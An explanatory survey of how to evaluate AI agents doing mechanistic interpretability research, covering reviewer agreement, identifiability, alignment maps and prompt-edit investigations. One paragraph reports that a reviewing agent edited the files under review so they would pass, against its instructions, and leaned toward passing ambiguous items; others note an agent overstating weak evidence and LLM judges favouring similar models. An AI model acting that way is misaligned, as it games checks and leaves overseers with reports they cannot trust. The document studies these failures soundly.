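Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate published work, such as the Mary-and-John circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open-ended question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had written the remaining ten.

MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%. These figures make the research look worse than it was. Many of the reproducibility failures were about code quality. Some of the code crashed in 73% of projects, although the agents often fixed it in the next block, and 63% of projects contained redundant code. The replicator's numbers fell outside the 5% limit in 37% of projects, but its conclusions differed from the original ones in only one of the 30 projects.

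Of the 30 projects, 24 reported their main results without error bars or significance tests. That is 80%, the same share that failed on coherence, so every project that failed on coherence had this omission. The 24 include all 20 of the agents' projects and four of the ten by human researchers.

Other failures were more serious. In the Mary-and-John project, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" its circuit. But the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found kept 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent recalled its conclusion from published research. In a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicts the claim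 that the circuit is important.

A subtler fault appeared in a project on acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the model's, but the replicator got 0.72 on the full dataset. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so in its report. It gained nothing by leaving this out, since the full dataset gave a better result, but the human reviewer still missed the omission.

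Projects by human researchers also had gaps. One project, on erasing concepts from language models, had no code for two of the analyses in its paper, including the tests of whether an attacker could recover the erased concepts.

### How far to trust the reviewer

Three experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklist, taking 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one. The experts recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these (77%) and reported 51 that the experts had not recorded. The paper's per-project averages imply about 68 of these additional failures, so the exact count is uncertain.

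Some of the extra failures were real, such as the undisclosed use of 20 examples. Others were matters of taste. For example, MechEvalAgent often marked code as redundant because an agent had copied a block instead of writing a reusable function, and the experts usually disagreed with that judgment.

The three experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments at 4.7 out of 5 or higher in all three areas. But the experts were all authors of the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project. There was therefore no independent check on the extra failures, and no measure of how often two experts would have agreed.

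Both kinds of reviewer made mistakes. One expert criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code switched only when the original model failed to load. In a project on multilingual instructions, only the human reviewer noticed that an agent had reported a neuron's effect on translation as its average effect across all tasks.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items in each area, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The checklist produced roughly 600 verdicts across the 30 projects, after leaving out items that didn't apply, and the experts recorded only 87 failures. A reviewer that passed everything would therefore have agreed with them on:

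(600 − 87) / 600 = 86% of items

It would also have caught no faults at all. The 67 failures caught out of 87 are better evidence that MechEvalAgent is useful.

Bai and colleagues also tested two limited versions of the system, and agreement with the experts fell steeply.

| What the reviewer could use | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, and could run the code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
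| All records, but could not run the code | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Final report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The report alone was almost enough to judge coherence. In the other two areas, the limited reviewers tended to fail whatever they couldn't check. The reviewer that didn't run code failed 87% to 90% of projects on each generalisability item, whereas the full system failed 3% to 10%. The drop in agreement shows that a reviewer needs to run the code to reach a verdict, but it doesn't show that the limited reviewers approved bad research.

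A reviewing agent also needs supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, although its instructions prohibited this. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to the files. They also noticed that the agent tended to avoid negative feedback, so it passed items when the checklist was ambiguous.

### Reproducing a claim without the paper

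A stricter way to test a claim is to give it to someone who has never seen the original method. *Mechanist* used this approach to compare research agents. Each system received the main claim of a recent interpretability paper, but not the paper or its code, and had to design its own experiments to test the claim. The comparison covered 16 papers and three systems: Mechanist, Claude Code, and AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating whole research projects.

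Three human experts scored the results on four aspects of reliability. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for carrying out the experiments and 86.5% for analysing the results. These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's.

Some of the differences would be hard to see in a report. Testing one claim required a steering experiment with a particular method of finding directions. Mechanist used that method, but Claude Code substituted a different one. Mechanist also chose its steering strength using separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength without testing alternatives.

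Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the same work and also ranked Mechanist first, but their scores for the systems were closer together. The human experts ranked Mechanist first in all nine research areas, whereas LLM judging ranked it first in only five. The paper attributes the difference to human experts noticing subtle errors in method more readily. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't identify the experts or say whether they knew which system had done the work. If they knew and favoured Mechanist, that would also have widened the gaps in their scores.

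The scores measure how well the systems did the research, not whether the claims are true. Every system had the expected result in advance, and every claim was a finding reported in a paper. Including some false claims would have made the test more informative by showing whether Mechanist, which has its own verification agent, rejects them.

### Review by people who had studied the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents without a known answer. Its researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

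The paper with the lower score was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to find a way to detect when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, preferably from the model's internal activity. It tried a few internal signals, none of which worked better than methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no useful internal signal exists. The expert called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals is weak evidence that the rest would fail too.

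AI reviewers had raised the same objection before the agent finished. One pointed out that negative results from six hand-designed statistics could not rule out every internal signal. But the AI reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

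The AI reviewers' reliability is hard to judge from these two papers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The agents' reviewer was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" when the experts thought the paper should clearly be rejected.

The human grades have limits too. They cover only two papers, neither of which studied a circuit, and the graders knew that an agent had written them. The graders had also answered the questions in their own way, so they may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review might not have been better. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

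### Errors that the investigator and reviewer share

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent that ran the investigation. Suppose the agent reaches 100 conclusions, of which 20 are false, and the reviewer approves 72 of the 80 true ones. If the reviewer also approves four of the false ones, 95% of the approved conclusions are true. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the agent and approves 12 false ones, only 86% are true.

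MechEvalAgent's replicator is a new session of the same model, so it has the same weakness as Mechanist's verification agent. If the model tends to treat a small ablation effect as proof that a head is unimportant, it will probably do so again when it reviews the work.

Having a different company's model review an investigation helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. After accounting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed in this way only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, and about seven points more often in a larger set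 of 349 models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the strongest reviewers may also be among the least independent.

Shared errors can also distort grading. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that LLM judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

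Taking a majority vote among more reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. A lone objection to an agent's conclusion is therefore worth investigating. MechEvalAgent's rule that one failed run fails the item at least reveals such objections.

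None of these studies examined reviews of interpretability research, where the overlap may be larger or smaller. The overlap should matter least for checks that depend on running code. The replicator got 0.72 on the acronym task because it used the whole dataset, and it didn't need to understand the circuit better than the first agent. Deciding what the circuit does is more vulnerable to shared errors because it depends on the model's judgement.

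### When a reproducible result has the wrong explanation

Repeating an experiment can show that its result is stable, but the result may still have several explanations. In Mechanist's belief study, removing head L4.H1 made Pythia-1B much worse at reporting what James believes. Rerunning the same code on the same prompts should produce about the same drop in performance, whether the head tracks beliefs or only responds to the repeated name "James".

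A replicator that follows the original plan does not resolve this ambiguity. It writes new code, which can expose a bug, but it tests the same hypothesis with the same kind of prompts and the same intervention. If it reaches the same conclusion, this may only mean that two sessions of one model interpreted the numbers in the same way. The agents in the study of tabular models had also supplied code that reproduced their results, but this did not justify concluding that all possible signals would fail because a few had failed.

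Testing on another model may not help either. If a second model also has a head that responds to repeated names, removing that head could produce the same drop in accuracy, and the belief explanation would appear to generalise.

To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to propose a rival explanation and run an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as replacing the second "James" with "He". Another check is to repeat the analysis on a null model. MechEvalAgent's checklist requires neither test. It checks whether the agent justified its conclusion, but an agent can do that persuasively without considering any alternative.

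Bai and colleagues compared MechEvalAgent with human reviewers, so their results don't show how often it approves a false explanation. Tan acknowledged in his talk that he and his collaborators did not know how to evaluate the evaluator. Researchers could start with transformers compiled from known programs. They could prepare investigations of these models with working code and accurate numbers, give half of them a false conclusion, and count how many of those MechEvalAgent passes.

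## Why conclusions about an unfamiliar model stay unverified

Researchers could test MechEvalAgent with false conclusions about compiled transformers, but they can't do this for an unfamiliar model because nobody knows which conclusions about it are false. They can still run the usual tests on the model, and the agent's explanation may pass them all. The more often a wrong explanation would also pass, the less confidence that result justifies.

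### From a passed test to a probability

Suppose that 30% of the explanations an agent proposes are true, and that a true explanation passes a certain test 90% of the time. If f is the false-pass rate, then:

chance that a passing explanation is true = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × f)

If the false-pass rate f is 0.2, an explanation that passes has a 66% chance of being true. If f is 0.5, the chance is 44%, so the explanation is more likely false than true. For the chance to reach 95%, f would have to be about 0.02.

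The result also depends on the starting assumption that 30% of the agent's proposals are true. With f at 0.2, if only 10% of proposals are true, 33% of those that pass the test are true, and if 60% are true, that figure rises to 87%. A researcher who has only the unfamiliar model and the agent's report knows neither f nor the share of proposals that are true.

To measure f, she needs many explanations that she already knows are false. If a test rejects 150 out of 150 false explanations, she can be 95% confident that its false-pass rate is below 2%. The 163 components in Khan and colleagues' benchmark would be enough if someone wrote one false explanation for each. The result would hold for small transformers with known programs, and she would have to assume that it also holds for the model she cares about.

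### Carrying the rate to a new model

That assumption is risky because a false-pass rate depends on the mistakes an agent makes as well as on the test. Suppose a test lets through 5% of crude mistakes, such as naming the wrong task, and 60% of near misses, such as describing a head that matches repeated names as one that tracks beliefs. If a fifth of the wrong explanations in a benchmark are near misses, the overall rate is:

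f = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16

If half of the wrong explanations of a new model are near misses, the same test has a false-positive rate of 0.325. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance that a passing explanation is true falls from 71% to 54%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on small transformers did not carry over to Llama-3-8B, where a signal of the answer less reliably indicates which components matter.

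A researcher can partly check whether an unfamiliar model resembles the benchmark model by measuring how often other components compensate for a removed one, or how often interventions push neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen found that interventions pushed neurons out of range far more often in one test on Qwen2.5-7B than in GPT-2 and Pythia, so a rate measured on one ordinary language model may not hold for another. A difference in such measurements is good reason to distrust the benchmark's rate, but models with matching measurements could still differ in their mechanisms, which the investigation was supposed to find.

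### Several explanations that all pass

The tests may also fail to single out one explanation, even if the agent runs them carefully. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe this problem using the statistical term "identifiability". An explanation that meets a fixed set of standards is identifiable if no incompatible explanation also meets them.

They studied a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including:

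- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Only a network that follows the first formula has to compute at some point whether both inputs are 1. A full explanation therefore includes the formula the network follows and the neurons that compute each step.

Méloux and colleagues searched for such explanations in two ways. First, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for sets of logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons on which interchange interventions always gave the predicted output. They found 159 ways to place the formulas in the network that passed this test, with at least one for each formula.

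Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits.

These counts overstate the difficulty in some respects. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves little data for telling two explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though with no clear further drop after four gates. A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same components, which might narrow the choice much further. Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible could also be true together, because they differ only in where the network computes a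 step, and a network can compute the same thing twice, roughly as GPT-2 Small does with its backup name movers.

There is little evidence from larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers, but those layers were again only three neurons wide. They accept that large language models may behave differently, and ask anyone who believes the problem disappears with size to show why.

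Their proposed remedies are only partly convincing. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one extra node. Stricter standards look more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component it ignores. The two searches also applied different standards, so fewer explanations would qualify if they had to satisfy both.

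Another reply is that science can accept rival accounts. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. This is less reassuring for an agent's report, because two explanations of a model may agree on every experiment the agent ran and disagree on the next one. For example, "tracks beliefs" and "matches repeated names" both fit *Mechanist*'s results for head L4.H1, but they make different predictions once "He" replaces the second "James".

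### Mappings that fit any algorithm

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to decide which part of the network's state stands for which step of the explanation. For example, if the explanation is that a layer of a language model records the order of the names in a Mary-and-John sentence, the researcher has to specify where in the layer's thousands of numbers that record is. An alignment map does this by translating the state h into new coordinates, φ(h). The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with values from another prompt, then translates the result back. DAS, which trains directions for patching, allows only maps that rotate the state.

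Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that limit, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every possible output has an internal state that produces it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs from the states and substituting a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm predicts. Since every algorithm for the task passes this test, passing it provides no evidence about the network.

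The maps even fitted networks that could not perform the task. The experiments tested an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

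Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe their proof as a case of extreme overfitting. They exposed the overfitting by testing the map on prompts with names absent from its training data, where accuracy was low. Ordinary held-out prompts had not exposed it because they reused the training names. Rotations followed the model's real performance more closely than flexible maps did, but even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation was supplying part of the answer.

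Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the general approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of allowed translations, so a result that depends on allowing all translations is unsurprising. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier, arguing that loose definitions of computation make it trivial to say that a physical system runs a program. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of translations should depend on what people want from the explanation, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. They add that every causal variable found so far in a pretrained large language model could be located with linear maps.

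This is a good reason to restrict the maps, but restricted maps can also support false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the deliberately false hypothesis that Pythia-1B uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They trained a map that rotates the model's state and then applies a linear change to only two of the resulting coordinates. When they patched one coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the model became much more likely to continue with a plural verb.

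The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, but it does not normally connect them. The map connected them, so a difference in gender moved the state along the direction for number. Unlike the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, both of these can be active on ordinary text, which makes the error harder to notice.

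The same thing happened with a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to store this carried one. If they do, replacing their values with those from "18 and 11", where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such patches worked with high accuracy. But when the researchers removed the coordinates, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated, so the removal is strong evidence against the hypothesis but not proof.

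An agent that patches whole heads, as Haklay and colleagues' agent does, trains no map and so avoids this problem, but it can reword its description until the description fits the results. In both cases, fit alone is weak evidence when the agent could have made many other explanations fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can be valid even for one network and one algorithm.

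### Evidence without an answer key

An explanation of an unfamiliar model can still be tested. A result supports the explanation if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false, and refutes it if it could hardly occur when the explanation is true. Neither requires already knowing the correct explanation. But finding the error rate, meaning how often conclusions that passed the same tests were false, requires knowing which of those conclusions were false.

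Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs can support or refute an explanation, but only if someone who hasn't read the explanation would probably get the prediction wrong. Anyone who speaks English can predict that a good language model will answer "Mary" to the usual prompt, so a correct prediction there is little evidence about what the heads do. If the model works by dropping whichever name occurs twice, it should have trouble when both names occur twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". A person could test that prediction on any model without knowing its circuit. If the model did just as well as on the usual prompt, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

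New examples can also expose an unstable circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a concept's examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. If an agent's circuit for Portuguese changes a lot with different Portuguese paragraphs, the agent has not found a single circuit for Portuguese. Even a circuit that stays the same may have the wrong description.

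Agreement between methods raises confidence only if the methods fail in different ways. The test in the earlier example had a false-pass rate of 0.2. If we add a second test that true explanations also pass 90% of the time, the benefit depends on how many of the wrong explanations that passed the first test also pass the second.

| Share of surviving wrong explanations that also pass the second test | Chance that an explanation passing both is true |
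|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% |

In the last row, the second test adds nothing. Patching and steering along the same direction may be close to that case, because a direction that wrongly connects gender with verb number could pass both tests. Removing the direction is a better second test, as the addition example shows. For an unfamiliar model, however, nobody knows which row applies.

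A researcher can better estimate the pipeline's error rate by planting known mechanisms in a copy of the target model. She could add 20 mechanisms, run the pipeline on each and count the wrong explanations. This leaves less doubt that the benchmark resembles the target, because most of the network is the same. Liu and Chen similarly planted hidden pathways to test whether their detector could find them.

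The estimate would still be rough. If the pipeline explained four of the 20 mechanisms wrongly, its true error rate on such mechanisms could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A larger problem is that planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that develop in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn of this for the hidden behaviours in AuditBench. Failure on planted mechanisms is therefore a clear reason to distrust a pipeline, but success is weaker evidence that its other conclusions are right.

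*Parasite Features* suggests a test that needs no retraining. The researcher writes hypotheses that the model's behaviour contradicts, such as the one about gender and verbs, and counts how many pass. This would measure a false-pass rate in the target model itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for examples and did not estimate such a rate, but their method could be used to estimate one.

These hypotheses, however, are unusually easy to recognise as false. A language model acting as the investigating agent might reject the claim about gender based on its training on English text, without using the experiment's results. The false explanations that mislead researchers are consistent with the studied model's behaviour, and they may pass tests more or less often than absurd ones do.

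### Swapping attention heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a substitute that uses the target model's behaviour in place of published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends, called the KQ circuit, and another that determines what it copies to the output, called the OV circuit. Haklay and colleagues swap these separately on 40 prompts and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

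distance = ½ × (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the probabilities before and after the swap are identical and grows as they move apart.

They use these distances to grade the way an agent has sorted the heads into groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is:

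silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. Scores near 1 mean the groups are compact and well separated, and a negative score means a head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the six tasks. It also gives Kendall's τ, which measures whether groupings with better silhouette scores also match the published groups better. A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

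| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Completing an acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Naming an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Tracking which box holds an object | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

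The published groups scored well above random groups on every task, so the test detects something about what heads do. For example, the name movers in GPT-2 Small were closer to one another than to other heads. But the published groups scored only 0.02 to 0.21, so they overlap a lot by this measure.

On the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-160M, the silhouette score had almost no correlation with closeness to the published groups (τ = 0.034, p = 0.81). Choosing the higher-scoring of two groupings would give the one closer to the published answer only about 52% of the time, compared with 87% in GPT-2 Small. The published groups may be partly responsible, since this circuit includes the doubtful previous token head and the agent's best grouping scored 0.15, above the published grouping's 0.10. Without a known correct grouping, nobody can tell whether the swap test or the published grouping is wrong.

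The test also has limits that better data would not remove. It scores only the groups, not their descriptions, so an agent that sorted every head correctly but described every group wrongly would get a perfect score. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. Two heads that do the same job in different layers may seem different, because each has adapted to the inputs of its own layer. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs. That is reasonable where a higher score means a more accurate grouping, but a researcher can't check this on an unfamiliar model.

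### Whether prediction and control are enough

Requiring an answer key may seem unfair, since other sciences do without one. Neuroscientists reach conclusions that hold up even though they can't look up how a brain works. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to argue that researchers should look for interventions for which rival accounts of a component's role predict different results.

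In one example, mice have to remember a planned movement for a short time. Neurons in both halves of the brain are active during the delay. Each half might maintain the plan alone, the two might hold separate copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Together, these results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no single silencing experiment would have shown.

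An investigating agent can use the same approach, and it is easier to apply to a language model than to a mouse. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can observe and change any part of an artificial network, limited mainly by computing power. So a conclusion that has held up in several such experiments deserves more confidence than one that has held up in a single ablation, and an agent's conclusion shouldn't be dismissed just because there is no answer key.

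Neuroscientists rarely know the error rate of a conclusion either, but important findings in their field gain support as different groups repeat and extend them over many years. An automated pipeline, by contrast, can produce thousands of explanations that nobody will examine again. People who use these explanations in bulk need to know roughly how many are wrong, and they can't estimate that from a few well-tested examples.

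A more radical reply is that researchers should stop trying to establish the true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a practical goal and have a measurable result. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or steering, and developing complex ones only when those fail. It still welcomes exploratory research if the work ends with a proxy task that checks whether the finding is useful.

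*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods in work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that he considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team and helped to found mechanistic interpretability, so his change of view carries some weight.

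This approach avoids much of the identifiability problem. Someone who only wants to steer the model doesn't have to choose between two incompatible explanations that lead to equally good steering. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate, provided researchers state their practical goal. Researchers can also measure success on a proxy task on an unfamiliar model, with an error rate, which they can't do for the truth of an explanation.

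*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only research that wins on the metric will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would prove useful. Both objections concern how a field should choose its projects, and they don't show that a measured practical result is unreliable.

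Control in one experiment does not guarantee control in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the coordinates for the carried 1 were useful for changing the answer to a sum but nearly useless for stopping the model from adding, so the two effects had to be measured separately.

Some questions also can't be settled by a proxy task. A developer can measure how well steering changes a model's answers on a set of test prompts. But if an agent reports that the model has no component that recognises when it is being tested, the developer would want to rely on that report in situations the tests don't cover. If the model did have such a component, but it stayed inactive on every available prompt, both the report and the proxy task would still look correct.

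## Use on large production models

When developers decide whether to release or repair a model, they have no verified account of its internals to check their findings against. In 2026 several groups published investigations of large chat models under these conditions. One group looked for the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts, without examining the internals.

### Explaining strange answers by editing prompts

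*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in a chat model and tries to explain it. Its targets include Google's Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Nobody had planted the behaviours, so their causes were not known in advance.

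The target model first answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. CHIVE investigates a behaviour if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the answers. In one case, a user had asked Gemma to explain a script with this function:

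```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma generated the false claim that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and then adds 2.

Before any experiments, Opus 4.6 writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether the answer treats "max" as the upper limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applies this question to every answer. Because the wording never changes, an agent can't keep a hypothesis from failing by redefining the behaviour halfway through, whereas *Mechanist*'s iteration agent can change its metrics after a failure.

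The investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. When it renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in one of 30 answers, down from 26. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the names instead of tracing the arithmetic.

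The experiments support only the first half of that conclusion. They show that the names change the answer, but the agent changed nothing inside Gemma, so it has no evidence about whether Gemma traced the arithmetic. Gemma might have computed the right range before the names changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not internal computation, but an agent can easily move from describing one to describing the other.

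Finally, a judge reads the record and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. It checks whether the yes-or-no question is fair, whether each edit matches the agent's description of it, and whether the experiments isolate the cause. For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues kept only investigations whose five scores averaged at least 8. The judge was Opus 4.6 again, so it may overlook the same alternatives as the investigating agent. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as facts.

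An agent that removes one sentence at a time can also miss a cause if another sentence is enough to trigger the behaviour. Similarly, backup heads in GPT-2 Small hid the effect of removing the name mover heads.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in model use. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $26,000 on 28,330 cheaper investigations to produce training data. That is far more investigations than people could check by hand.

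### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was "yes" if the measured change was at least 50 points and "no" if it was at most 15. Excluding changes between 15 and 50 points was sensible, because with 30 answers with the edit and 30 without, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about 25 points.

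Some predictors had only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The tools were SAE features, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words.

No tool improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues compared predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma using AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a true claim above a false one. Across all the settings they tried, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The overall result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 then adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't improve the predictions either.

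The tools sometimes helped. On the randomNum claim, the NLA described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the names as the cause. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. They usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see these in the transcript and needed to know how they were connected. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, an LLM judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only 0.6%.

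For behaviours like these, the result is good evidence that reading activations adds little to what a strong model can learn from the transcript. It is not evidence against agents such as HyVE that intervene on a model's internals, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching. Those methods would have been too close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict.

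The test may also favour relying on the transcript, because agents thought of every edit in the test after reading the prompt and the answers. The test is therefore unlikely to include causes that nobody would suspect from the text, which is where tools that look inside the model should be most useful. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories.

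Supporters often argue that these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to find the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, trained before the cases were published, for five guesses. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this cause as its first guess in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in three.

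In all four cases, both models included the cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a small sample, and the descriptions may have contained hints because the people who wrote them knew the answers. But if a language model can list the right cause without a tool, the harder problem is telling which guess is correct.

### Whether most neurons have one main job

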